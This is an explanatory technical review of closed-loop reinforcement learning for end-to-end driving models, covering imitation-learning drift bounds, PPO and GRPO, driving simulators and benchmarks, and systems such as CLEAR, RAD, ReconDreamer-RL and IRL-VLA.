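# Closed-loop reinforcement learning for large driving models without full simulators, and the evidence from learned world models

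## What is closed-loop training, and what does a simulator contribute to it?

Closed-loop reinforcement learning trains a driving model by practice. The model acts, the traffic situation changes as a result, and a training algorithm adjusts the model according to how well the driving went. Most large driving models instead learn from recordings of people driving, by reproducing what the human driver did at each moment. Researchers call the trained model a policy. Its input is sensor data, mainly camera images, along with the car's speed and a navigation command such as "left" or "straight". Its output is either a driving action (steer, brake) or a planned trajectory, which is a series of positions for the next few seconds. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a neural network already trained on images and text.

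A driving policy can learn a lot by imitation, and training usually starts there. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages: imitation of recorded driving, then post-training, which covers any later refinement that uses another signal. Reinforcement learning is one kind of post-training, and the policy needs somewhere to practise. Public roads are a poor place for this. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that changing a car's software on the fly is dangerous, deliberately putting people in hazardous situations is unethical, and rare events take extremely long to occur.

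So the practice happens in a simulator, and simulators that render realistic camera images are slow and costly. Several groups have tried to do without one. In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) state the aim as reinforcement learning "without heavy simulator". Whether that can work depends on what the simulator contributes.

### Why a cloned policy drifts

Behaviour cloning means training a policy to copy recordings of an expert. Each training example pairs an observation with what the expert did next, and training adjusts the network to minimize the average difference between its output and the expert's. If the output is a list of positions, the difference is a distance. If the output is a sequence of tokens, as in many VLAs, the difference is measured with the same prediction loss that language models use. This is open-loop training because the recordings are fixed, so the policy's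 choices during training don't affect what it observes next.

On the road, the policy's choices change what it receives next. Suppose it steers slightly too far to the right. The car then sits a little off the lane centre, and the camera image differs slightly from anything in the recordings, because the human drivers rarely drove there. This makes the policy's next output slightly less reliable, which may push the car further off centre, and the error may keep growing until the car leaves the road. Statisticians call this mismatch between training inputs and inputs in use covariate shift. The growth of the error is called the compounding error problem.

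Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert in the situations the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1. Then the expected total cost of the cloned policy, J(π), satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

The square arises because a first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with probability about ε at each, and can lead to up to T more mistakes. In the worst case, everything after the first mistake is unfamiliar to the policy, so it fails at every remaining step.

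A policy that decides ten times a second makes 100 decisions in a ten-second drive. If it errs once in a thousand decisions, the chance of at least one mistake during the drive is roughly 10%. In the worst case, every step after a mistake is also bad, so a mistake at a random moment spoils about 50 steps on average, and the policy averages about 5 bad steps per drive. The bound gives 10, about twice that. Without compounding, the same error rate would average 0.1 bad steps per drive.

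The remedy that came out of this work is to collect the expert's answers in the situations the learner gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, named their version DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation. In the first round the expert drives and the learner trains on the result. In each later round the learner drives, the expert states what it would have done at every step, the new pairs join the old ones, and the learner trains again on the whole pile. The final policy is whichever one does best on validation. For a policy with error ε on the states it visits itself, the bound becomes

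J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uεT,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

| Length of drive | Decisions T | Cloned policy, εT² | Expert labels the visited states, uεT with u = 1 | The same with u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |

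With ε at 0.001, the cloned policy's bound at 100 seconds equals the number of decisions, so it no longer rules anything out. In the table's cloning column, ε is an error rate on the expert's states. In the other columns, it is an error rate on the learner's own states, which are more varied, so the same value is harder to reach. Also, u is small only where mistakes are recoverable, as when a car is half a metre off centre. A collision is not recoverable, and in the worst case u grows with T and the advantage over cloning disappears.

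DAgger also needs an expert that can supply an action at any moment, and it is impractical for a person to provide steering angles for thousands of frames that somebody else drove. Driving researchers usually substitute a privileged teacher, a policy that receives the exact positions of everything in the scene and supplies targets for a student that has only camera images. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, write the objective this way, with separate observation functions for the student and teacher. The exact positions normally come from a simulator.

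Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the quadratic growth comes partly from the choice of loss in the analysis. With the logarithmic loss, a deterministic expert, and one network shared across all time steps, the imitator's shortfall under plain cloning grows linearly in T, and querying the expert interactively cannot improve on that without further assumptions. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to remove the effect of task length, the shortfall did not grow as the task got longer.

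Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for actions that are real numbers, like a steering angle. They showed that a policy's error in use can exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with T, even in systems that damp out disturbances on their own. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from expert data, including offline reinforcement learning, so long as the resulting policy is smooth and deterministic or adds only a fixed kind of noise. The two papers are compatible because Foster and colleagues assume that the learner can match the expert's exact choice with high probability, which is feasible for tokens but not for real numbers.

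Simchowitz and colleagues also list ways to avoid the exponential result: policies that output several actions at once and carry them out as a chunk, diffusion policies (which start from random noise and refine it into an action), and demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies the first and last. Many driving policies already plan several seconds at a time, often by diffusion, so the exponential result may not fully apply to them. But a car in traffic typically carries out only the beginning of each plan before planning again, which probably loses some of the benefit of chunking. Neither bound determines how far a particular driving model drifts, so that has to be measured.

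Another complaint against cloning, besides drift, is that a loss that measures distance to the human recording can give good and bad driving the same score. Yang and colleagues give the example of two trajectories equally far from the human one, where one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

### Reinforcement learning, briefly

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's answer with a number. At each step the world is in some state, say the positions and speeds of all the vehicles. The policy takes an action, the state changes, and the policy receives a reward: positive for progress along the route, perhaps, and strongly negative for a collision. One run through a sequence of steps is a rollout. The return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later ones discounted,

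return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

for some γ a little below 1. At ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a crash five seconds away counts for about 60% of a crash now. The goal of training is a policy with the highest expected return.

The raw return is a noisy measure of whether an action was good, because a good action in a hopeless situation still leads to a low return. Most algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the return after the action minus the return expected from that state. A second network, the value function, predicts the expected return. If it predicts 8 and the rollout yields 10, the advantage is +2 and training should make the action more likely.

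The question is how much more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, answered it with a cap, and their algorithm, PPO, is now a standard choice for this kind of training. Write ρ for the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and A for the advantage. PPO maximises the average over all steps of

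min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A ),

where "clip" means that values of ρ outside the range count as the nearest end of it. (The width of 0.2 is adjustable.) Say A = +2 and the update has raised the action's probability from 10% to 15%, so ρ = 1.5. The uncapped term is 3.0 and the capped one 2.4. PPO uses 2.4, and since pushing ρ still higher would not raise that figure, the incentive to go on stops. Now let A be −2 with the same ρ: the update has made a bad action more likely. The two terms are −3.0 and −2.4, the minimum is −3.0, and the full penalty applies. The cap limits how much the objective can reward a change and never softens the penalty for a harmful one.

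Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The second average is negative because the unclipped version scored far below a random policy on one task.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a close relative, GRPO, for language models. GRPO drops the value function and instead samples a group of outputs for the same input, then computes each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

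PPO improves the policy using only data from the current or a very recent version of it, so new rollouts have to replace the old ones after each update. According to Rowe and colleagues, such methods typically need billions of steps, and with a large model each step also takes compute to run and update the network. How much training is practical therefore depends on how much compute each simulated step takes.

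### The four jobs of a driving simulator

A full simulator, one that takes a policy from camera image to score and back round again, does four separable things.

The simulator moves the policy's own car, called the ego vehicle, which is the easy part of simulation. Commonly, a controller turns the planned trajectory into steering and acceleration, and a "kinematic bicycle model" then calculates the car's motion as if it had one front and one rear wheel. This takes little computation, but it leaves out effects such as tyre slip.

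A simulator also moves the other road users. The crudest method replays the recorded paths of the other vehicles regardless of what the ego vehicle does. A better method uses a rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model, in which each car adjusts its speed to the gap in front. Other simulators use learned traffic models or let copies of the policy drive all the cars. The hard part is making the traffic realistic, because people negotiate, hesitate and make mistakes in ways that simple rules do not reproduce. Computing power is rarely the obstacle.

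The simulator produces the sensor images, which takes most of the resources. Artists can build the scenes by hand, as in the widely used simulator CARLA, or software can rebuild a recorded street. One such method, 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), represents the scene as many small coloured blobs and renders it from new viewpoints. Rowe and colleagues describe the whole field as a trade-off between speed and fidelity, with abstract simulators at one end and photorealistic ones at the other. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) note in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that simulation is also sequential. A drive usually has ten or more frames per second, and each frame depends on the action before it, so a single drive cannot be split across machines.

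Finally, the simulator scores the driving. With exact positions and a map, a few geometric checks can show whether the car hit anything, left the road, ran a red light or made progress. These checks take little compute, but they only work if the simulator has those positions.

Every alternative to a full simulator uses a learned network for some of these jobs, handles others conventionally, and sometimes drops one. A reward model is a network that predicts the score a trajectory would receive. A world model predicts how the scene will develop given the policy's actions, either as compact internal features (a latent world model) or as camera images (a video world model). A render-free simulator works like a conventional simulator but represents the scene as map lines and boxes, without generating camera images. The table shows how the jobs are typically divided, though individual systems combine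 elements from different rows.

| | Ego vehicle | Other road users | Camera images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | Vehicle model | Replay, rules or learned traffic | Rendered at every step | Rules applied to exact positions |
| Reward model | Not simulated during training | Only implicit in the predicted score | Recorded images only | A network's prediction |
| Latent world model | Part of the predicted features | Part of the predicted features | None; features stand in for them | Usually a network's prediction |
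| Video world model | Vehicle model or the network | Whatever appears in the generated video | Generated at every step | A separate network or rules |
| Render-free simulator | Vehicle model | Rules, replay or copies of the policy | None | Rules applied to exact positions |

The method in the reward-model row has the fewest components, so it should need the least compute. It also has no component that produces a next observation, which bears directly on whether such training counts as closed-loop.

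### Three set-ups that share a name

In the literature on driving, "closed loop" refers to at least three arrangements, and they do not offer the same protection against drift.

In one form of training, the policy receives a single recorded scene and outputs one plan, typically four seconds long. A light simulation then moves the car along the plan among the other vehicles and computes a score. Unlike cloning, this method judges a plan by its consequences, so a plan that differs from the human's can still score well, and one that nearly matches it can score zero for clipping a kerb. But the policy makes only one decision per scene and never receives an image from the place where its plan ended, so its small errors never lead it into new situations. Jiang and colleagues call their training "close-loop" although a reward model judges planned trajectories in place of a simulator. Strictly, training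 is closed-loop when the policy's actions determine the situations it meets next, so scoring single plans does not qualify.

Another arrangement runs the rollout inside a world model. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes such a model as a network that compresses sensor readings into a compact state and predicts how that state changes under hypothetical actions. The policy acts, the network predicts the result, and the policy acts again on the prediction. This closes the loop, since errors carry over from one step to the next and the policy can learn to correct them. But the accuracy of the predictions limits what the policy can learn, and the network was trained on recordings of mostly competent driving. It therefore has the least data on the situations a drifting policy gets into, where the policy needs its predictions to learn to recover.

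The last arrangement is a rollout in an interactive simulator that tracks where everything is. NVIDIA uses a lane change to illustrate how this differs from replay. A replay may keep the neighbouring car on its recorded path, while a simulator with reactive traffic lets that car respond. Some interactive simulators, however, still replay the other vehicles and close the loop only for the ego vehicle.

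### The tests

The same distinctions run through the benchmarks on which researchers report results. *NAVSIM* belongs to the single-plan kind. It offers itself as a middle ground between comparing plans with recordings and running a full simulation. The policy receives real camera images and outputs a four-second plan; a controller and bicycle model carry the plan out, and the other vehicles replay their recorded motion. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

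PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12.

NC stands for no at-fault collision, and DAC for drivable area compliance, which means the car's outline stays on the road. TTC, or time to collision, checks whether the car would soon hit something if everyone held their speed and heading. C is comfort. EP is ego progress, which *MORE* (2026) defines as distance gained along the route relative to a safe upper limit that the rule-based planner PDM-Closed estimates for the same scene.

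Version 2 of the benchmark comes from Cao and colleagues and extends the score to EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16.

The new terms are driving direction compliance (DDC), traffic light compliance (TLC), lane keeping (LK), and two comfort measures, history comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC). Most terms are either 0 or 1. A plan that breaks no rule, makes 80% of the possible progress, and fails only extended comfort scores (5 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 0)/16, or 0.81, which papers report as 81. If the same plan leaves the road, it scores zero. NC can also be ½, a softer penalty for hitting a static object. If the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in the same scene, the term counts as 1, so that a policy does not lose points for, say, crossing the centre line to pass a parked lorry.

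Version 2 differs from version 1 in two further ways. First, the other vehicles now react, following the Intelligent Driver Model, although the policy still gets no new input during its four seconds. Second, version 2 adds another stage of testing. Before any policy is tested, the benchmark uses 3DGS to render camera views from positions near where the human driver ended up, spaced every half metre sideways up to two metres and every five metres lengthwise. The policy plans again from each view, and its second-stage score is an average that gives the most weight to the views closest to where its first plan ended. The final score is the product of the two stage scores, so a policy that scores 0.8 on each stage ends with 0.64.

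The second stage tests only one recovery, from a position the benchmark's makers chose. Cao and colleagues checked how well the benchmark approximates interactive simulation by running 83 planners in nuPlan, an interactive simulator without camera images. The two-stage score correlated with the nuPlan score at r = 0.89, a modest improvement on single-stage scoring, which was already a decent proxy at 0.83. The comparison left out three of the score's nine terms because nuPlan does not support them. Every planner also received exact positions and maps instead of camera images, so the comparison gives no direct evidence about policies that drive from cameras.

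EPDMS figures are hard to compare because they come from different test splits and different versions of the scoring code. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) notes that the navtest split, a large set of ordinary scenes, uses the single-stage score, while the navhard split uses both stages and yields much lower numbers. The same policy may score 85 on navtest and 50 on navhard. *DriveFuture* (2026) also separates EPDMS from EPDMS*, which comes from an earlier version of the code without the corrected exception for human rule-breaking.

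The remaining tests, Bench2Drive and longest6 v2, are interactive and run in CARLA. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes, each built around one awkward situation such as a cut-in or a blocked lane. It reports a driving score and the share of routes the policy completes without fault. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of one to two kilometres in dense traffic. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. Under the usual rules the factor is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a completed route with one of each scores 42. Because the penalties multiply, a policy with the same rate of error scores far lower on long routes than on short ones. CARLA gives full interaction, but its images look like a computer game.

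HUGSIM, by contrast, rebuilds real streets with 3DGS and lets the policy drive through them step by step, at four levels of difficulty from easy to extreme. It reports route completion and the HD-Score, which combines completion with safety and comfort checks. The test is hard. In the comparison by Rowe and colleagues, average route completion ranged from 31% to 50% and the HD-Score from 13 to 39. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, also runs policies in reconstructions of recorded drives and counts events such as collisions and departures from the road. These reconstructions are most faithful near the recording car's path, so a policy that strays far from it receives less reliable images.

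## What does reinforcement learning in a full simulator achieve, and at what cost?

The case for a substitute depends on how well training in a full simulator works and what resources it requires. A 2026 training run in the CARLA simulator used 40 GPUs for about six days. It doubled a large model's driving score on long routes but barely changed its score on short ones. Reinforcement learning in 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS) reconstructions of real streets has cut collisions by more than half, but the tests closely resembled the training.

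### The cost of one step

A step of closed-loop training has four parts. The simulator moves the vehicles (physics) and draws what the cameras would see (rendering). The policy computes its next action from those images (the forward pass). The training algorithm later uses data from the step to adjust the policy's weights (the update).

*ReconDreamer-RL* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured rendering speeds of 135 and 125 frames a second for two 3DGS simulators, and 0.21 for EmerNeRF, a different kind of neural reconstruction. Rendering one frame for each of 100 million steps would take a single renderer about nine days at 125 frames a second and about 15 years at 0.21. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026), which uses 3DGS scenes sparingly, timed the forward pass of several driving policies at each planning step.

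| Part of the step | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | A bicycle model updates position and heading with three short formulas | Negligible |
| Rendering | The simulator draws a frame | 7–8 ms with 3DGS, nearly 5 s with EmerNeRF |
| Forward pass | The policy turns images into a plan | 23 ms and 112 ms for two smaller policies, about 1 s for two large ones |
| Update | The network processes the step again and computes how each weight should change | About three forward passes' worth of arithmetic per pass over the data, if all weights are trained |

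These timings only give orders of magnitude, because they come from different machines and a GPU that processes images from many simulators together spends less time on each. Still, they show that rendering isn't always the slowest step. Six camera images at 8 ms each take about 50 ms, which is comparable to the forward pass of a small policy and far less than that of a large one. If a policy needs a second to plan, removing the images from the simulator saves little time unless the policy also gets smaller.

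Da Col and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on camera images takes a lot of compute because the method explores inefficiently and the simulator has to render every exploratory step.

### CLEAR, a large run in CARLA

*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues at Qualcomm AI Research, 2026) describes such a run for a VLA with roughly a billion parameters. The model builds on InternVL3-1B, a pretrained model of images and text, and largely follows the design of SimLingo, an earlier driving VLA. It first learns by imitation from SimLingo's dataset of about 3.1 million samples of expert driving.

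The imitation-trained VLA outputs two lists of points. One traces the path the car should follow, and the other gives the positions it should reach at successive moments, which imply a speed. CLEAR keeps both lists and learns a correction to them. It measures how far left or right the VLA's path lies at four fixed distances ahead of the car. A small network takes these four offsets, the implied speed and the VLA's internal features, and outputs a probability distribution over five corrections, one for each offset and one for the speed. The system then samples the corrections from that distribution.

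Suppose the VLA's path lies 0.4 m to the left at one of the four distances and the sampled correction is 0.6 m to the right. The car aims for a point 0.2 m to the right. Fixed limits keep the corrected values within a sensible range, and an ordinary controller converts them into steering, throttle and brake. PPO adjusts the corrections during training, while the VLA's vision encoder and language model stay frozen.

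Exploration starts from competent driving because a correction of zero reproduces the pretrained plan. Shi and colleagues also trained a version that discarded the waypoints and output steering and throttle directly. Its driving score on longest6 v2 was 33.9, compared with 39.9 for the version with corrections.

The policy receives a simple reward for progress along the route, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults. Colliding or running a red light brings a fixed penalty and ends the episode.

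Most of the engineering went into keeping CARLA running. One CARLA server takes about 6 GB of GPU memory, so 64 of them need 384 GB. The eight H100 GPUs that hold the policy have 640 GB in total, and the policy needs much of that. CARLA's rendering software also crashed often during training, especially inside containers. Shi and colleagues therefore moved the simulators to 32 older V100 GPUs on separate machines and connected them to the H100s over encrypted network tunnels. Each 32 GB V100 has enough memory for five servers, but the team ran two on each because that gave the most stable training.

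The full run collected 100 million samples in about six days. Some arithmetic on those figures gives a price per sample:

- 100 million samples in 518,400 seconds is about 190 samples a second, or three a second from each simulator.
- 40 GPUs for 144 hours is about 5,800 GPU-hours, of which the simulators used 4,600 and the policy 1,150.
- Each sample therefore cost about 0.17 seconds of a V100 and 0.04 seconds of an H100.

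The simulators took 80% of the GPU-hours but a smaller share of the money, because they ran on V100s, which are much older and cheaper chips. Three samples a second is slow for a single simulator. The third of a second between samples includes physics, rendering, network traffic, waiting for the policy's output, and pauses while the policy updates.

On the long routes of longest6 v2, reinforcement learning raised the imitation-trained model's driving score from 18.4 to 39.9 and its success rate from zero to 25%, or nine of 36 routes. The driving score of a second version, built on the InternVL2-1B backbone that SimLingo uses, rose by a similar amount, from 13.1 to 37.4.

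Smaller runs did much worse:

| Run | Samples per update round | Update rounds | Driving score | Success rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | – | 18.4 | 0% | 21% |
| 10 million samples | 1,024 | about 9,800 | 12.7 | 0% | 17% |
| 40 million samples | 4,096 | about 9,800 | 25.3 | 14% | 33% |
| 100 million samples | 16,384 | about 6,100 | 39.9 | 25% | 47% |

The 10-million-sample run left the policy worse than before it started. Shi and colleagues say it failed to converge with such small batches. Total samples and batch size grew together in this comparison, so it can't separate their effects. But the number of update rounds did not grow, which suggests that the amount of data used for each update matters a good deal. A team with a tenth of the samples could not expect a tenth of the improvement. The score was still climbing steeply at 100 million samples,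 so the run doesn't establish the best score this method can reach.

### Why the gain almost vanishes on short routes

On Bench2Drive, CLEAR scored 86.8 against 85.1 for SimLingo. Part of that small difference comes from CLEAR's newer backbone. With SimLingo's backbone, CLEAR scored 85.9, and the success rate rose from 67.3% to 68.2%, a difference of two routes out of 220. HiP-AD, an earlier planner, also scored 86.8.

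Route length explains some of the contrast, since the same rate of error lowers the score far more on a long route. A Bench2Drive route is about 150 m long and contains one difficult situation, while a longest6 v2 route contains 5 to 21.

We can roughly estimate how much this explains by assuming that serious failures occur at random along the road, that each one ends the drive, and that every longest6 v2 route is 1.5 km long. SimLingo completed 19.6% of the average route, and CLEAR with the same backbone completed 41.9%. That corresponds to a failure about every 300 m for SimLingo and every 720 m for CLEAR. At these rates, SimLingo would finish 61% of 150 m routes and CLEAR would finish 81%.

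The first figure is close to SimLingo's measured success rate of 67.3%, but the second is far above CLEAR's 68.2%. Route length can therefore explain why the same imitation-trained model looks strong on one benchmark and very weak on the other. It can also explain why any improvement would look smaller on short routes, but not why the improvement there is almost zero.

Bench2Drive's breakdown by skill suggests another reason. With the backbone held fixed, reinforcement learning raised the scores for overtaking from 57 to 66 and for giving way from 53 to 69, but lowered those for emergency braking from 88 to 83 and for handling traffic signs from 83 to 68. The overall score hardly changed. Shi and colleagues took their training routes and reward from CaRL, an earlier project that also supplied the longest6 v2 benchmark, so the training probably prepared the policy more for the kind of driving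 in longest6 v2 than for the wider range of situations in Bench2Drive.

The baseline that a substitute for the simulator has to match therefore depends on the test. CLEAR's gain on long routes in dense traffic is large and takes thousands of GPU-hours, while on short routes good imitation already scores nearly as well as reinforcement learning.

### Training in reconstructed streets

A policy trained on CARLA's game-like images may not work well on real camera images. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a policy in 3DGS reconstructions of real streets. It selected 4,305 short clips of dense, risky traffic from 2,000 hours of human driving and fitted a separate 3DGS model to each. It used 3,968 of these scenes for training and the other 337 for testing.

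RAD's policy first learns to perceive lanes and vehicles, then to imitate human drivers, and then practises driving in the reconstructed scenes. Every half second it chooses one sideways and one forward movement from separate lists. A bicycle model computes the car's motion, the 3DGS model renders the new camera views, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion.

The policy receives a penalty for hitting a moving object, hitting a static one, straying too far from the human driver's path, or turning too far from that path's direction. PPO uses the penalty for hitting moving objects to adjust forward movement and the other three to adjust sideways movement. Because these penalties are rare, Gao and colleagues added a second training signal based on which way the car should correct. If the car is about to hit something ahead, this signal raises the probability of every slower option,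 whereas PPO alone would only lower the probability of the chosen option.

The training also alternates between reinforcement learning and more imitation, to keep the driving humanlike. The number of collisions depended heavily on these choices:

| Version of RAD | Share of test scenes with a collision |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.143 |
| Four reinforcement steps per imitation step | 0.089 |
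| The same mix with PPO but without the directional signal | 0.249 |
| The same mix with the directional signal but without PPO | 0.187 |

The best version collided in 30 of the 337 scenes and the imitation-only version in 77. VADv2, the strongest of the other imitation-trained planners in the comparison, collided in 91. However, the fourth row shows that a photorealistic simulator and a standard algorithm did no better than imitation until the designers also gave the policy a signal for which direction to correct in.

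*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, describes reconstruction-based simulators as complex and costly. The group instead trained mainly in BEV-Warp, an environment that renders no images. Many driving networks convert their camera images into a bird's-eye-view feature map, a grid of numbers that describes the scene from above. BEV-Warp takes the map that the network computed from the recording at each moment and shifts and rotates it to match the simulated car's position. For example, if the policy has steered the car a metre to the left of the recorded path, everything in the map moves a metre to the right.

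This let the team train on 20,000 clips, about five times as many scenes as RAD used, without reconstructing any of them. In the policy, a diffusion model proposes 32 trajectories, and a second network scores them and picks one. Reinforcement learning trains the scoring network, because giving a whole trajectory one score is easier than adjusting every point in it. The diffusion model learns from its own plans after the system has slowed them down where a collision threatened or sped them up where the car lagged behind.

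On 512 difficult clips in BEV-Warp, the collision rate fell from 0.533 for the imitation-trained baseline to 0.234. The car made slightly more progress on a separate set of clips chosen to test efficiency, so it didn't avoid collisions just by driving slowly. Gao and colleagues also trained the scoring network on 1,044 3DGS scenes and tested it on 256 others. RAD-2 collided in 64 of the test scenes and RAD in 72, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

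BEV-Warp works only with policies that use such a feature map, because a VLA that reads camera pixels directly has no map to shift. The method also ignores hills and the car's pitch and roll, and it cannot show anything the recording car's cameras missed.

Ni and colleagues kept the images and tried to improve them. Their system, ReconDreamer-RL, trains RAD's policy in scenes reconstructed from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. While building each scene, it renders views from paths the recording car never took, cleans them up with a video diffusion model, and fits the reconstruction to the cleaned views. The diffusion model runs before training starts, so rendering remains almost as fast as in RAD.

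ReconDreamer-RL also makes the training scenarios harder. One component rewrites the paths of nearby vehicles so that they cut in or brake suddenly. Another adds lane changes and sharp turns to the imitation stage, because recorded driving is mostly straight. On the team's own test, RAD had a collision ratio of 0.238. Repaired views alone reduced it to 0.172, adding the disruptive traffic reduced it to 0.117, and then adding the extra manoeuvres reduced it to 0.077. With the traffic and manoeuvres but without the repaired views, the ratio was 0.122, so the harder scenarios contributed at least as much as the repaired views.

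In cut-ins, the ratio fell from 0.317 to 0.089. But the test included edited scenes, so ReconDreamer-RL, unlike RAD, had already been trained on the kind of event being tested.

Collision figures from these papers are not comparable with one another, as RAD's own results make plain:

| Test in 3DGS scenes | RAD | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| RAD's 337 scenes | 0.089 | – |
| ReconDreamer-RL's nuScenes scenes, some of them edited | 0.238 | 0.077 |
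| RAD-2's 256 high-risk scenes | 0.281 | 0.250 |

RAD's collision ratio triples from the first test to the last. The choice of scenes affects this ratio as much as the choice of method does.

### What reconstruction does badly

3DGS renderings deteriorate quickly to either side of the recorded path. *ReconDreamer#* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with FID, which compares a set of rendered images with a set of real ones; lower scores are better. The comparison includes Street Gaussians, a 3DGS method without generative repair, and the paper's own system, which repeatedly retrains its repair model on the kinds of error that the reconstruction makes.

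| Dataset | Sideways shift | FID without repair | FID with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaSet | 0 m | 14.6 | 12.8 |
| PandaSet | 2 m | 66.3 | 52.7 |
| PandaSet | 3 m | 80.7 | 63.8 |
| Waymo | 3 m | 130.8 | 66.4 |
| Waymo | 6 m | 213.0 | 95.0 |
| nuScenes | 3 m | 149.5 | 105.4 |
| nuScenes | 6 m | 247.7 | 134.0 |

Three metres is a little less than the width of a typical lane, so an ordinary lane change is enough to cause the problem. Repair helps most at the larger shifts, but on PandaSet, views shifted by 2 m are still about four times as far from real images after repair as views on the recorded path.

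Better-looking images also don't guarantee a correct road. When Liu and colleagues added their improved repair model without their improved model of the road surface, FID at 6 m on Waymo improved from 112 to 100, but lane markings matched their true positions slightly less well. The loss of lane accuracy may matter more for a policy that steers by those markings. The repair model's output also can't be checked against the recording on surfaces that the recording never showed, and *RGE-GS* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single drive along a road often captures its structure incompletely.

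This weakness affects training. RAD ends an episode as soon as the car collides or strays too far from the human driver's path, because the renderings after that are usually too noisy to learn from. The policy can therefore practise correcting only small errors. RAD also reports poor renderings of dimly lit scenes and of pedestrians, whose bodies change shape as they walk.

RAD also replays recorded traffic that doesn't react to the policy, and better images would not solve this. If the policy brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may hit it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. After a collision from behind, RAD's directional signal makes faster options more likely, so the policy may learn to speed away from cars that would have stopped. BEV-Warp has the same limitation because its shifted maps contain the recorded traffic. ReconDreamer-RL gives selected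 vehicles new paths, which makes the traffic more varied and dangerous, but these paths are planned, so the vehicles still don't react when the policy tries to merge.

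## Can a learned reward model replace the simulator?

A reward model can grade many driving plans on recorded camera images without rendering new frames. IRL-VLA, which Bosch and several universities published in August 2025, trains a large driving model this way. Reinforcement learning raised its driving score from 74.4 to 74.9. The car made much more progress but collided slightly more often. It is also doubtful that the reward model saves much computation, because the score it predicts already took little compute to calculate.

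### The three stages of IRL-VLA

The first stage is ordinary imitation. The policy combines a vision-language model, which produces decisions such as braking or changing lane, with a perception network that maps lanes and vehicles from above. A diffusion planner then takes a set of typical trajectories with random noise added and refines each one into a candidate plan with a confidence score. For candidate k, let τ̂ₖ be the refined plan and ŝₖ its confidence. The label yₖ is 1 if this candidate should match the human's trajectory τ, and 0 otherwise. The imitation loss is

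L_IL = Σₖ [ yₖ·|τ̂ₖ − τ| + λ·BCE(ŝₖ, yₖ) ],

where BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. The first part pulls the matching candidate towards the human's path. The second trains the policy to pick out that candidate.

In the second stage, Jiang and colleagues build the reward model. NAVSIM's rule-based simulator scores a large collection of trajectories, and a network learns to predict those scores from the camera images. The network computes a bird's-eye-view feature map and reads off the features at each waypoint of the plan, so a plan that crosses a kerb picks up the features computed for the kerb. Eight small output networks, called heads, turn the result into predicted scores:

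| Heads | Possible values | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ego progress | Anything from 0 to 1 | Squared error |
| Drivable area, traffic lights, time to collision, lane keeping, history comfort | 0 or 1 | Binary cross-entropy |
| At-fault collision, driving direction | 0, ½ or 1 | Cross-entropy over three classes |

The ninth EPDMS term, extended comfort, has no head because it needs two simulations per scene.

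Human drivers rarely crash or leave the road, so a network trained only on their trajectories would have almost no examples of low scores. The team therefore recorded the planner's intermediate trajectories at every diffusion step, along with their scores. It also grouped human trajectories into 32 to 8,192 typical shapes and scored those in each scene, even when they didn't suit the road. Finally, it ran the simulator with the car starting from several positions in each scene.

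The third stage is reinforcement learning with PPO. The policy proposes a group of trajectories for a recorded scene, and the reward model predicts the eight scores for each and takes their weighted sum. The algorithm combines this sum with a value network's estimate, then standardises the results within the group, as GRPO does. A diffusion planner reaches its plan through a chain of small random refinements, each with a known probability, so the log-probability of the whole plan is the sum of the refinements' log-probabilities. Training raises or lowers this log-probability according to the advantage.

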